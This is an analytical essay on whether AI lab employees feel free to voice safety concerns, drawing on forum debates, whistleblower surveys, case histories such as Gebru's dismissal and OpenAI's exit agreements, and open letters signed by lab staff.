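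Outsiders who distrust a leader may still be persuaded by hearing about an event. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 that heard a case for AI safety rules. In the first round, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the appeal to the three men with an account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had never heard of, and the new script was much more persuasive.

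Engagious also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people to the versions at random, so the attack may not explain the whole effect. Participants in the first round supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Outsiders may therefore want regulation even if a lab leader fails to convince them of the danger.

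## What lab staff say about speaking freely

When AI lab staff say little in public about the dangers of their work, outsiders can't tell whether they aren't worried or are worried but don't feel free to say so. In 2025 employees of several labs discussed this on LessWrong, a web forum popular with people who worry about AI. They were replying to *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, an essay by Ishual (the pen name of Samuel Buteau) and Bagiński.

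The essay was about people who join a lab to make it safer, even though they think the race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could kill everyone. Buteau and Bagiński wanted those who would prefer a ban to say so publicly, whether or not they kept their jobs. They wanted people with influence inside a lab to press it not to punish such statements, and, if the lab refused, to tell the public. They also wanted everyone else to praise staff who joined and spoke out, and to be "deeply skeptical of the motives" of those who joined and kept quiet.

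They compared the situation to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, so each settles for a rabbit unless she knows the others want the stag too. Researchers at rival labs might likewise all prefer to stop, but carry on because none knows the others would stop as well.

Some readers disliked the idea of distrusting people who stay silent. One called it an attempted threat. Another predicted that if speaking out became the norm, peers would often pressure each other to make extreme statements. Those statements would then be weaker evidence of what people believe, because some people would make them to fit in.

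### What employees replied

One OpenAI researcher disagreed with much of the essay and opposed any ban or pause. But he supported a colleague who had just criticised the race in the same discussion, and thought OpenAI and other labs needed a culture where employees felt free to discuss such things. Because critics mainly fear the people who disagree with them, his support is better evidence of tolerance than support from someone who shares the critic's views, but it doesn't show what the company's executives would tolerate.

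Another OpenAI employee felt good about making AI more capable and thought the chance of it wiping out humanity in the next few decades was tiny. He also opposed a pause, but would happily support agreeing in advance to ban dangerous kinds of superintelligence. An outsider who counted only calls for a pause would have missed his support for a ban.

The bluntest reply came from an Anthropic employee who thought people at labs were generally too guarded and was speaking out "in the interests of normalizing such behavior". The employee called humanity's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and was about 70% confident that halting progress worldwide for a few decades would be a substantial improvement. The employee still thought working on Anthropic's models was probably good on balance because it gave the company more influence, but would probably resign if large numbers of people at other labs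 shared this view of AI progress and would act on it. In Granovetter's terms, the employee's threshold was near zero for speaking out but high for quitting.

The employee regularly expressed such views inside Anthropic and found that this had few social consequences, but didn't expect the same to be true at other labs. So a newcomer at Anthropic may hear from colleagues that blunt criticism is normal, while an equally worried newcomer elsewhere hears nothing of the kind. However, the employee was describing only conversations inside the company, and was confident enough to do so in public.

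Some people seem to have needed only an invitation to speak publicly. One person had said many times in conversation that they supported a worldwide ban or pause, but couldn't remember ever writing it in public. Another reader thanked all the lab employees who had backed a moratorium in the comments. The essay may have worked like the poll in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, giving people who already agreed a reason to act at the same time.

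### Would a few more voices matter?

The longest exchange was between Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. Nanda declined to do what the essay asked. He didn't think a ban was politically achievable, or that making AI safe was so hard that every other plan would fail. He also thought a public statement would probably either go unnoticed or annoy the colleagues he needed to persuade. He accepted that critics could treat his silence as suspicious, but asked them to remember that he might simply disagree.

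Soares thought that staying quiet to protect one's influence could be right for each researcher and still mislead the world. He said many policymakers don't know whether the race to superintelligence is real or whether it is dangerous, and they look to lab staff for clues. If every worried employee stays quiet, policymakers see no alarm and do nothing. Each employee then has to use her influence inside the lab to make up for a lack of regulation that her silence helped cause.

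Nanda replied that policymakers already hear some experts call the race madness and others deny it. He thought a few more lab employees speaking out wouldn't change that, especially as many safety staff sincerely oppose a shutdown. Soares said there was a big difference between warning of "lots of risk" and begging the world to shut down every lab, including one's own. He argued that people expect anyone who fears extinction to say the second, and notice when they don't. He said he had heard this reaction from several elected officials.

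Officials who react this way may be reading too much into the silence. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a given safety researcher wants everyone to stop. If she assumes half of the researchers who want this would say so publicly, hearing nothing should lower her estimate to 33%. If she knew that only one in 20 would, her estimate should fall only to 49%. Soares's report is some evidence that silence misleads people, but he gave no names or numbers, and MIRI probably meets officials who are already curious about the danger.

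Nanda was interested to hear more about the officials, but he still doubted that staff could make much difference when Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most famous scientists, was already saying such things and lab chief executives were not. He said he would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees out of thousands could be persuaded to join in.

Soares agreed that 50 people would be hard to reach, but thought that even 12 respected people inside one lab would widen the range of opinions their colleagues could voice without seeming extreme. He expected this to be easier inside a lab than among policymakers, because colleagues know that the staff believe their own warnings, while policymakers can dismiss a warning by assuming that they don't. The lab's leaders might also find the idea easier to express once it was acceptable inside the lab.

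In a company of 3,000, 12 people are 0.4% of the staff. In Granovetter's model, a group that small can start a cascade, particularly if colleagues give respected people extra weight. But this works only if others privately agree and are waiting for about that many people to speak. Nanda's doubt that many staff agree is therefore the most damaging one for Soares's plan. Neither man had a count of how many do, but an anonymous vote at one lab on whether everyone should stop, taken before any campaign, would help to settle the question.

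Nanda and Soares disagreed less about how to change opinion within a company. Nanda suggested circulating an internal memo or posting the best examples of alarming AI behaviour in popular internal channels. He expected this to be very hard, though easier as AI became more frightening, and he thought doing it badly would harm the cause. Soares conceded that, for a little-known researcher, a brave and sincere attempt to change the internal culture was probably even better than a public statement.

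### Permission to appear in the media

Soares thought that when safety researchers gave cheerful podcast and newspaper interviews about their work and never mentioned that they found the whole situation crazy, audiences came away believing that scientists had things under control.

Nanda agreed that this was a real drawback and explained why it was hard to avoid. He was describing how he expected any large company to behave and didn't cite Google DeepMind's written rules. An employee needs permission to speak to a journalist on the record or appear on a podcast, and the company gives it partly because it trusts her not to say something that makes a damaging headline. Its communications department often demands the right to edit the podcast, and the podcast's makers have reason to agree because they want to interview other employees later. If she causes trouble, the company stops giving her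 permission. She can sometimes make a point in jargon, such as "self exfiltration" for an AI model's escape from a data centre, but then fewer listeners will understand her.

His expectations for different kinds of criticism were roughly as follows.

| What the employee does | What Nanda expected |
|---|---|
| States her real views in a company-wide Slack channel | Colleagues notice, with less risk than in public |
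| Posts them on an obscure blog | Quite possibly nobody notices |
| Writes a provocative post that spreads widely | Less serious than an unapproved interview |
| Says she wants AI development to stop during an approved podcast | Perhaps a warning, and probably no more permission |
| Keeps giving inflammatory interviews after the company tells her to stop | Possible dismissal |

Soares had in mind a mild comment, such as a friendly remark at the start of an interview that the world would do better to stop. He thought a company that withdrew permission over such a remark would be using its safety researchers to make dangerous work look responsible. Nanda thought the company would be protecting its image, as large companies ordinarily do, and that audiences should assume anyone representing a large company isn't fully speaking their mind. But he admitted that listeners to his recent podcast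 might draw wrong conclusions if they thought he was speaking freely.

Soares's best reply was that safety research is a special case. A company could reasonably object to an employee who kept raising unrelated politics in interviews. But labs cite their safety research to justify building dangerous systems, so a safety researcher's apparent calm helps the company in a way an accountant's does not. Soares thought a researcher who could stay only by hiding her view of the race might do better to resign and say why. He noted that someone at Anthropic could apparently express such views and still work there.

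Nanda answered that a company's media policy is weak evidence of how it makes other decisions. The people who approve interviews are there to limit bad publicity, and they don't decide whether a warning is important enough to justify bad publicity. Other people choose safety techniques or make decisions in an emergency, and he hoped to influence them. He thought a researcher who resigned over media policy would give up that influence because of a decision her most senior bosses might never have considered.

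Soares said that Google might well warn a researcher out of bureaucratic habit, and he advised that she respond by explaining why AI risk was different and pressing the company to decide. Either it would relax the rule, which would help everyone after her, or she would learn that its leaders really did want silence. The plan requires someone willing to receive the first warning. Prominent researchers are best placed to take that risk, and Soares thought companies would probably involve senior executives if enough prominent researchers pressed the point.

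### Fear of what exactly?

Nanda worried that if a few employees caused embarrassing headlines, senior figures at labs might come to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers" and listen to them less. Asked how likely this was, he said it had surely already happened to some degree, since leaders elsewhere must have noticed the turmoil at OpenAI. He stressed that he meant a preference for quiet employees, which might not stop anyone from speaking, rather than serious retaliation. He wasn't worried that labs would fire people for stating their views, because that would risk creating martyrs, though another commenter thought this gave the labs too much credit for foresight.

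On this account, much of the harm from speaking falls on the speaker's colleagues. This makes the problem harder than the one in Granovetter's model, where each person weighs only what she herself stands to gain or lose. A researcher with millions of dollars and no fear for her job might still keep quiet out of loyalty to her team, and her colleagues might want her to.

A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind had once shared Nanda's view but now agreed with Soares, because he thought most people in an organisation respond to what everyone else seems to be worried about and few act on their own beliefs. At OpenAI, and to a lesser extent at DeepMind, he had felt a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly. For a time he hardly cared whether he left OpenAI, yet he was still afraid of angering people enough to be fired. Looking back, he often could not find anything concrete that had been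 worth fearing.

His experience resembles the automatic deference that Detert and Treviño found in their interviews. He suggested looking for things to say that a company could punish only by being obviously unjust, so that even firing the speaker would embarrass the company more. This might help someone who can afford to lose her job, but it would be little comfort to an employee whose visa or mortgage depends on keeping that job.

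Buteau had heard similar fears in private. He condensed many conversations with friends into one dialogue, in which a friend at a lab refuses to say publicly that an international agreement would be better. The friend fears losing face with colleagues, then mentions possibly being fired. Buteau found this illogical, since a rule that bound every lab would burden the friend's employer less than a voluntary sacrifice would. The friend agreed about the logic but said "the vibes are all wrong". The dialogue is only Buteau's reconstruction, but it describes people who would not have joined the public discussion themselves.

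### Surveys of insiders

Public comments come from people who were willing to comment, so surveys should in principle give a fairer picture. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit based in Berlin that supports lab staff with concerns, carried out an early one. Nathan Labenz, a podcast host, summarised its findings in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* in 2025:

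- Most respondents did not know whether their company had a whistleblowing policy.
- Roughly half lacked confidence that they could tell whether something they saw was a serious cause for concern.
- None was confident that regulators would understand a concern and act on it effectively.
- More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.

Labenz did not say how many people had answered, which matters most for the unanimous result. If 26% of lab staff trusted regulators, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about one time in 20. A random sample of 100 would have the same chance of including none if only about 3% of staff trusted regulators. AIWI's other research reached few lab staff. Its founder, Karl Koch, corrected Labenz's description of its interviews, saying that it had spoken to 170 governance researchers and "some insiders". Labenz is a donor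 to AIWI and has helped it raise money.

Even so, the finding that half of the respondents doubted their own judgement is important, because no promise of protection would remove that doubt. An engineer who sees a model behave strangely may keep quiet because she can't tell whether the behaviour is dangerous. Detert and Edmondson described a similar belief, that one shouldn't raise a problem without solid data. A founder who admitted his own uncertainty might help her more than one who promised not to punish anybody.

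AIWI's interviews suggest how distrust affects lab staff. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes an insider who knew little about the company's procedures and found it "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". These are individual remarks, chosen by a group campaigning for change. But the first remark shows why publishing the policies could help, since an employee can read a public policy without revealing her interest.

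Few AI labs had a public whistleblowing policy in 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI linked to a public policy, xAI and Anthropic said they had policies that weren't public, and the Chinese lab Z.ai preferred not to answer. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Anthropic was about to publish its policy late that year. A public policy doesn't necessarily earn trust. Transformer pointed out that reports at OpenAI went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

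Even asking lab staff about speaking freely can cause trouble. Koch told Transformer that an AI company he declined to name had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for openness about whistleblowing systems. Employees who heard about the letter would have good reason not to answer the next survey.

AIWI has since designed a more careful survey with Coventry University, for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns people know of, how their company evaluates those concerns and what stops anyone from speaking up. Every question is optional, including the name of the employer, and AIWI promises not to rank companies, so respondents have less reason to make a rival look bad. To catch impostors, AIWI includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer. But in the invitation, AIWI promises "no metadata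 collection" and also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which might well deter a nervous employee. AIWI plans to publish a report on the answers.

The Institute for Classical Dialogue invited junior staff at AI safety organisations, such as the model evaluators METR and Apollo, to take a four-minute survey on whether they censor themselves in front of famous colleagues. The question is a good one, but the invitation contains no results. In it, the institute also described such silence as probably a serious problem, so respondents knew which answer the researcher expected.

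Other research suggests that staff had worries well before the public warnings of 2026. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) describes a government-commissioned report that found significant safety concerns among workers at some leading labs. Kuran's theory requires this kind of earlier evidence, but a count of how many staff were and were not worried would make it much more useful. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* reports a study that concluded that workplace culture stopped engineers from acting on risks they already knew about. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, argued that companies must change the conditions in which people build AI, because more training for individual engineers would make no difference.

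### Who answers, and what they know

The staff who are most afraid to speak are probably also the least likely to answer a survey. Suppose 400 of a lab's 1,000 employees are afraid. If 5% of them answer and 20% of the others do, only 20 of the 140 replies, or 14%, will come from frightened staff. A survey run by a whistleblowing charity might instead attract people with grievances. If 20% of the frightened staff answer and 5% of the others do, 73% of the replies will come from frightened staff. The true figure in both cases is 40%, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the error.

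Seniority causes a similar problem. Samuel Marks said in posts quoted by Fortune (2026) that concern rises with rank. If he is right, a survey answered mainly by junior staff will underestimate how worried the company's staff are. It may also overestimate how much they fear speaking, since senior staff have more protection.

Respondents may also misjudge what influences them. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an Anthropic employee wrote that owning company shares had no noticeable influence on them when they argued internally for things that would cost Anthropic money. The employee had considered irrevocably giving away all the shares, mainly so that there would be one member of staff whom nobody could suspect of that bias. Someone replied that people are poor judges of such influences on themselves. Giving the shares away would have convinced outsiders more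 than a sincere report of feeling unbiased, because it would have cost the employee money.

People may even falsify their preferences about freedom of speech itself. An employee who feels pressure to praise her company might publicly say that she can criticise it whenever she likes. Nanda's account of what companies discourage is therefore probably more reliable than a similar colleague's assurance that everything is fine, because Nanda's account doesn't make his employer look good.

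The consequences staff expect are a better guide to who will speak than the actual consequences. Granovetter's and Kuran's models depend on what people expect to happen to them, and the former OpenAI employee kept quiet because he feared a punishment that he later thought he had little reason to fear. A leader could have reassured him without changing any rules. But his account can't show what would have happened if he had spoken, and neither can a survey of people who stayed silent.

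Koch wants companies to publish statistics on how many staff use their internal channels and what happens afterwards. Labenz would add complaints of retaliation and how satisfied whistleblowers were. These figures would measure what happens to staff who speak up better than any survey of their fears. Readers would still have to interpret them carefully, because a lab with very few complaints might be treating its critics well or might have frightened nearly all of them into silence.

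## Case reports from 2020 to 2025

Labs publish little about what happens to staff who speak up, so people in the industry learn mainly from a few famous episodes. A researcher who is wondering whether to criticise her employer has probably heard about Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, even if she has never read her own employer's whistleblowing policy.

### Google and Timnit Gebru

Gebru co-led a small team at Google that studied AI ethics. In autumn 2020 she helped write a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Its topics included their energy use and the prejudices they pick up from their training text. An executive, Megan Kacholia, ordered her to withdraw the paper or remove her own name and those of her Google colleagues.

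*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes two emails that Gebru sent on December 1. In one, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she would leave once she had time to prepare her team. In the other, she told members of an internal mailing list for women that Google was silencing marginalised people, and advised them to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody acted on those documents. The next day, Google rejected her conditions and ended her employment immediately.

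Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation. Both agree that she had offered to leave later if Google refused her conditions, so this dispute is mostly about whether Google fired her by bringing that date forward. They disagree more about the paper. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes an email in which Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that reviewers had received the paper a day before its deadline instead of two weeks, and that it ignored relevant research. Gebru denied that two weeks was a requirement. CNN Business' *How one employee’s exit shook Google and the AI industry* reports that her team had looked at 140 recent papers and found that most had gone through review in a day or less.

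The whole field could follow the dispute because Gebru announced her dismissal on Twitter and Google made Dean's email public. Many people spoke out in response. More than 1,300 Google employees quickly signed a protest, and by March 2021 nearly 2,700 had, about 2% of the roughly 135,000 people who worked for Google's parent company. Google also lost an engineering director, David Baker, who resigned after 16 years and wrote that Gebru's firing had "extinguished" his desire to stay, as AI News (2021) reported. Some outside scientists refused to review Google's papers, according to VentureBeat (2020), and one turned down a $60,000 grant from the company.

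Gebru's own team was more frightened. Margaret Mitchell, who led it with her, told CNN Business that the team had been "terrified" that she would be next. Google suspended Mitchell in January and fired her in February, saying she had taken confidential documents. She believed the real reasons were her advocacy on race and gender and her support for Gebru. Alex Hanna, another team member, asked how anyone was supposed to know "what kinds of things you can say".

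The same dismissal could make collective protest more common and individual criticism rarer, because someone who signs a protest with thousands of colleagues is harder to single out than someone who publishes a critical paper under their own name.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Years later, many still mentioned Gebru as evidence of the risk that people from marginalised backgrounds take in this work. This fits Acemoglu and Jackson's prediction that everyone remembers what happened to a prominent person, including people who weren't there.

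But the interviewees had other reasons to feel exposed. One had left a company where he expected to discover a problem just before a launch and have no protection if he reported it. Others said that managers rewarded them for meeting product targets, and raising ethical concerns could delay that. They might have been just as nervous if they had never heard of Gebru, and may have used her story to explain a fear they already had.

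A formal rule could also have made Google's researchers more guarded. In 2020 Google introduced a review of papers on "sensitive topics", including bias in its own services, and told researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before working on them. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) cites three employees who dated the policy to June, six months before Gebru left. That summer a senior manager asked researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems. Their draft had raised concerns about disinformation and unfair results, but the published paper instead said such systems can promote accurate information and fairness. If Google's papers became milder in 2021, the review could explain the change even if nobody feared being fired.

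It was unclear what Google had punished Gebru for. Some employees thought managers were protecting a technology that mattered to the search business. Others suspected a turf war with rival teams. One researcher told Simonite that Gebru's readiness to confront colleagues was "very far outside the norm". Gebru recalled in MIT Technology Review (2020) that before she became a manager, someone had asked whether she knew she could get fired for things. Employees could conclude that they shouldn't criticise Google's products, or only that they shouldn't give their boss an ultimatum.

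### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI used paperwork that few people outside the company knew about to discourage former employees from criticising it. On May 17, Vox (2024) reported that departing staff had to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI or reveal that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. For some people, these were worth millions of dollars.

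Non-disparagement agreements bound hundreds of former OpenAI employees, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an essay posted soon after the agreements were exposed. Many current employees didn't know about the agreements, so these couldn't warn everyone at once the way Gebru's dismissal had. But an employee who had never heard of them could still notice that almost nobody who had left criticized the company. In Granovetter's model, the agreements removed some of the critics she might have counted before deciding whether to speak.

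Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement even though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. His willingness to give up that much money made his later warnings about OpenAI hard to dismiss as a bid for attention. We can't tell from his case how many of the people who signed also had criticisms, because they had promised not to voice them.

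OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign its exit documents. Vox's sources thought this was a change of policy. When the reporter, Kelsey Piper, asked whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." A day after the article appeared, Sam Altman admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he hadn't known about it and called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI. Piper then reported that Altman's signature was on company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI this power. He may have signed them without reading the clause, but employees had to decide whether they believed that.

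OpenAI soon emailed former employees to release them from their promises. Less than three weeks after the exposure, current and former lab staff published the "Right to Warn" letter. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses in some of its severance agreements. In July, one of its founders, Sam McCandlish, wrote that the company had started removing them on June 1 and that they conflicted with its mission. The timing suggests that Anthropic's leaders were also reacting to OpenAI's embarrassment.

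Altman's apology probably mattered less than the release. He admitted the fault only after a journalist had published it, so staff learned little about whether he would welcome criticism he could still keep private. The release let former employees speak without risking their shares. Even so, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted that few people had publicly confirmed being free to talk. Some may not have received the email. Others may have had nothing to add, or wanted to stay on good terms with people who could hire them again.

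### Geoffrey Hinton and the extinction statement

A year earlier, two public acts in the same month had made it easier to talk about catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, announced on May 1, 2023 that he had left Google. He wanted to discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He denied leaving to attack the company.

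News organisations around the world covered Hinton's departure from Google, and it made fear of AI look respectable because he clearly understood the technology. But the news might have discouraged a junior researcher at Google. Even Hinton, at 75 and with his reputation, had felt he could speak freely only after leaving. She might have concluded that a worried person should resign first, which she could afford much less easily than he could. Hinton did not say that Google had tried to silence him, and at his age he might have retired soon anyway.

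It is also hard to know how many of the later warnings Hinton prompted. Elon Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger had already raised alarms, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI* (2023) notes, though insiders' warnings attracted particular attention. ChatGPT had come out five months earlier, and GPT-4, a much more capable model, had followed in March. Those releases could have alarmed both Hinton and the people who spoke out after him.

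On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton and the heads of three competing labs: Altman, Dario Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The Center said that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. It hoped to open up discussion and create common knowledge of how many experts took those risks seriously.

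For lab staff, the statement differed from Hinton's resignation because the chief executives who signed it kept their jobs. An employee who said in June 2023 that AI might wipe out humanity was only repeating what her boss had signed, so colleagues could not dismiss her as hysterical without dismissing him too.

The statement helped her less if she wanted the company to stop. Its signatories hadn't asked for a pause, a law or any change in what the labs were building. The statement therefore made it safer to say that there was a risk, but not obviously safer to call for every lab to shut down, as Soares wanted.

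Some people did repeat the sentence, including Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who quoted it in her main annual speech that September. Her use of the exact words makes the statement's influence unusually easy to trace, but it doesn't show that the statement changed her mind or any law.

The signatories may not have changed their views. Altman had already written in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Rival chief executives were now saying so together, so none of them had to worry about being the only one to frighten customers and investors.

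### Jan Leike's reasons for leaving

Jan Leike helped run OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He resigned in May 2024 and explained why on X, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities for some time, according to Fortune (2024). The Decoder reported that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

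Staff who resign from a technology company usually thank their colleagues and say little about why they are leaving. Leike showed that a senior employee could make specific complaints instead. Altman publicly agreed with him that OpenAI had a lot more to do. A colleague who shared Leike's worries could then quote the chief executive in support, even though OpenAI had disbanded Leike's team.

Leike took a smaller risk by complaining publicly than most of his readers would have, and by the end of the month he had a job at Anthropic. His complaints also can't show how many people at OpenAI agreed with him. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that six months earlier, the vast majority of employees had threatened to quit unless Altman returned as chief executive.

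Another departure that month shows how easily an observer who saw only the order of the announcements could overestimate Leike's influence. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy at OpenAI, announced on May 22 that she had resigned and that she shared his concerns. She said she had decided independently and had given notice on May 14, a few hours before hearing that Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, were leaving.

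Krueger's account rules out Leike's departure as the cause of hers, but the news could still have affected what she said. Someone who has already decided to resign may be more willing to say why after a well-known colleague has done so. However, Leike posted his reasons on the same day that Vox exposed the exit agreements, and Altman promised to fix them a day later. By the time Krueger spoke, OpenAI had publicly backed away from its threat, which may also have made her more willing to speak. Her account doesn't show whether either influenced her.

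### Joshua Achiam and the subpoenas

Leike criticised OpenAI after resigning, but Joshua Achiam criticised it while he was its head of mission alignment. On October 10, 2025, Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, accused OpenAI of intimidation. Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees, had worked on a California law requiring AI companies to be more open about safety. Calvin said OpenAI had used its legal dispute with Elon Musk as a pretext to go after critics while legislators were still debating the law (Fortune, 2025).

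OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to Encode and other nonprofits. In many of them, it asked for the names of everyone who had ever funded the organisation and for all the organisation's communications about OpenAI's restructuring, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer said the company wanted to understand why Encode had joined Musk's legal challenge.

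Achiam replied to Calvin on X, at what he called "possibly a risk to my whole career", that "this doesn’t seem great." The Verge's *OpenAI allegedly sent police to an AI regulation advocate’s door* also quotes his warning that OpenAI mustn't become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

His colleagues could have taken this as encouragement or as a warning. A senior employee had criticised the company's legal tactics by name, so perhaps others could too. But he had also told them he thought it might end his career. If the head of a team was that worried, an engineer who had joined in the summer had good reason to keep quiet. Detert and Treviño's interviewees responded similarly to hotlines.

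OpenAI's treatment of Achiam afterwards therefore mattered at least as much as what he wrote. The company kept him on, and in February 2026 it disbanded the mission alignment team, made him its "chief futurist" and described the reorganisation as routine. Only an outright punishment or explicit thanks would have been easy to interpret. Colleagues could see the new job as a promotion, a way of moving a critic away from decisions, or a change unrelated to his post four months earlier.

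In this case, someone with little power also prompted a leader to speak. Achiam and other critics were reacting to Calvin, an outsider. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, suspected that "almost nobody" there had known about such tactics. If he was right, an OpenAI employee who objected the next day might have been responding to what she had just learned from Calvin, whether or not she had seen Achiam's post.

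### Kevin Weil and the Erdős problems

Leaders can also affect how much people exaggerate. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Erdős problems are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and many are very hard. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts.

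Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" in a reply quoted by Fortune (2025). On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed, which was useful but not what Weil had announced. The Decoder reported that Hassabis called the episode "embarrassing" and that Yann LeCun, then Meta's best-known AI scientist, mocked OpenAI for believing its own hype. Weil deleted the post and said he had misunderstood Sellke, according to Sherwood News.

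A norm against claiming other people's results clearly existed already. Weil said he had made a mistake, as people usually do when they accept the rule they have broken, rather than arguing that some exaggeration is normal in marketing. The rebukes reminded staff who were watching that others would enforce the norm.

The norm against inaccurate claims was easy to enforce in this case, because anyone could check Weil's claim against a published paper and Bloom had no boss at OpenAI. Hassabis and LeCun worked for competitors, so they risked little by criticising him and may have enjoyed it. An OpenAI employee who noticed the error first would have been in a more awkward position, particularly if she had to correct a vice president in public. A similar norm for forecasts of when AI will become dangerous is much harder to enforce, because nobody can look up the answer.

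We can't tell from Weil's withdrawal whether others at OpenAI became more careful. He might have deleted the post after Bloom's correction even if no famous scientist had joined in. To find out whether the embarrassment had a wider effect, someone would have to compare the accuracy of samples of lab staff's claims about mathematics from before and after that weekend.

### Who is missing from the record

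Case reports are good evidence of the order of events and of the reasons people gave. They reveal possibilities that survey writers might not think to ask about, such as a secret agreement that silences former staff. They also show that some obvious interpretations are wrong, as Krueger's dates did.

Journalists write about the people who speak. Suppose 40 employees at one lab notice a serious problem and two go public, while at another lab only two notice one and both go public. Newspapers would report two whistleblowers at each lab, even though 38 people kept quiet at the first and nobody did at the second.

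*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that in at least 90% of its cases the whistleblower worked for the organisation responsible for the wrongdoing. That helps in deciding whom a whistleblower programme should protect, but neither this figure nor a larger collection of cases would show what share of employees who see wrongdoing report it. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and could interview only 25, which brought them closer to those who stay silent. Some who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, but others gave no reason, and people ignore researchers' emails for many reasons besides fear.

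Famous cases also give a distorted picture of disputes over papers. Researchers at Google told Simonite that they could usually work through managers' objections to a paper. A researcher who softened two paragraphs and published would not have appeared in a magazine, so an outsider who knew only about Gebru would overestimate how often such disputes end in dismissal. The outsider would also not know about researchers who dropped a project before a manager could object.

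The closest test of whether Gebru's dismissal from Google in December 2020 discouraged critical research would be to compare monthly counts of critical papers by researchers at Google and at similar companies from 2019 to 2022. If the count fell only at Google, a decline starting in June 2020 would suggest that the new review was the cause, while one starting after Gebru left would suggest that her dismissal was. But papers take months to write, so even this comparison might not separate the two effects.

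## What open letters show: who signed, and where

Signatures on an open letter are easier to count than critical papers by a company's researchers are to find. A letter has a date and a demand, and most signers give their employer and often their job title. Lab staff have signed four prominent letters since 2023. In November 2023, OpenAI employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, whom it had just fired as chief executive. Current and former staff of two labs published "A Right to Warn" in June 2024. Employees of Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", about military uses of AI, in February 2026. Staff of several labs released "Pacing the Frontier", about the speed of AI development, on July 28, 2026.

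| Letter | Demand | Signatories | Share of staff | Had leaders backed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | Bring back Altman and replace the board | Over 700 | Over 90% of about 770 | Several executives signed |
| A Right to Warn, June 2024 | Let staff raise concerns without retaliation | 13, including former staff | Under 1% of current OpenAI staff | No |
| We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026 | Refuse to let the military use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight | 573 at Google and 93 at OpenAI by February 28 | Under 0.5% of Google, perhaps 1–2% of OpenAI | Altman and Google's chief scientist had taken similar positions |
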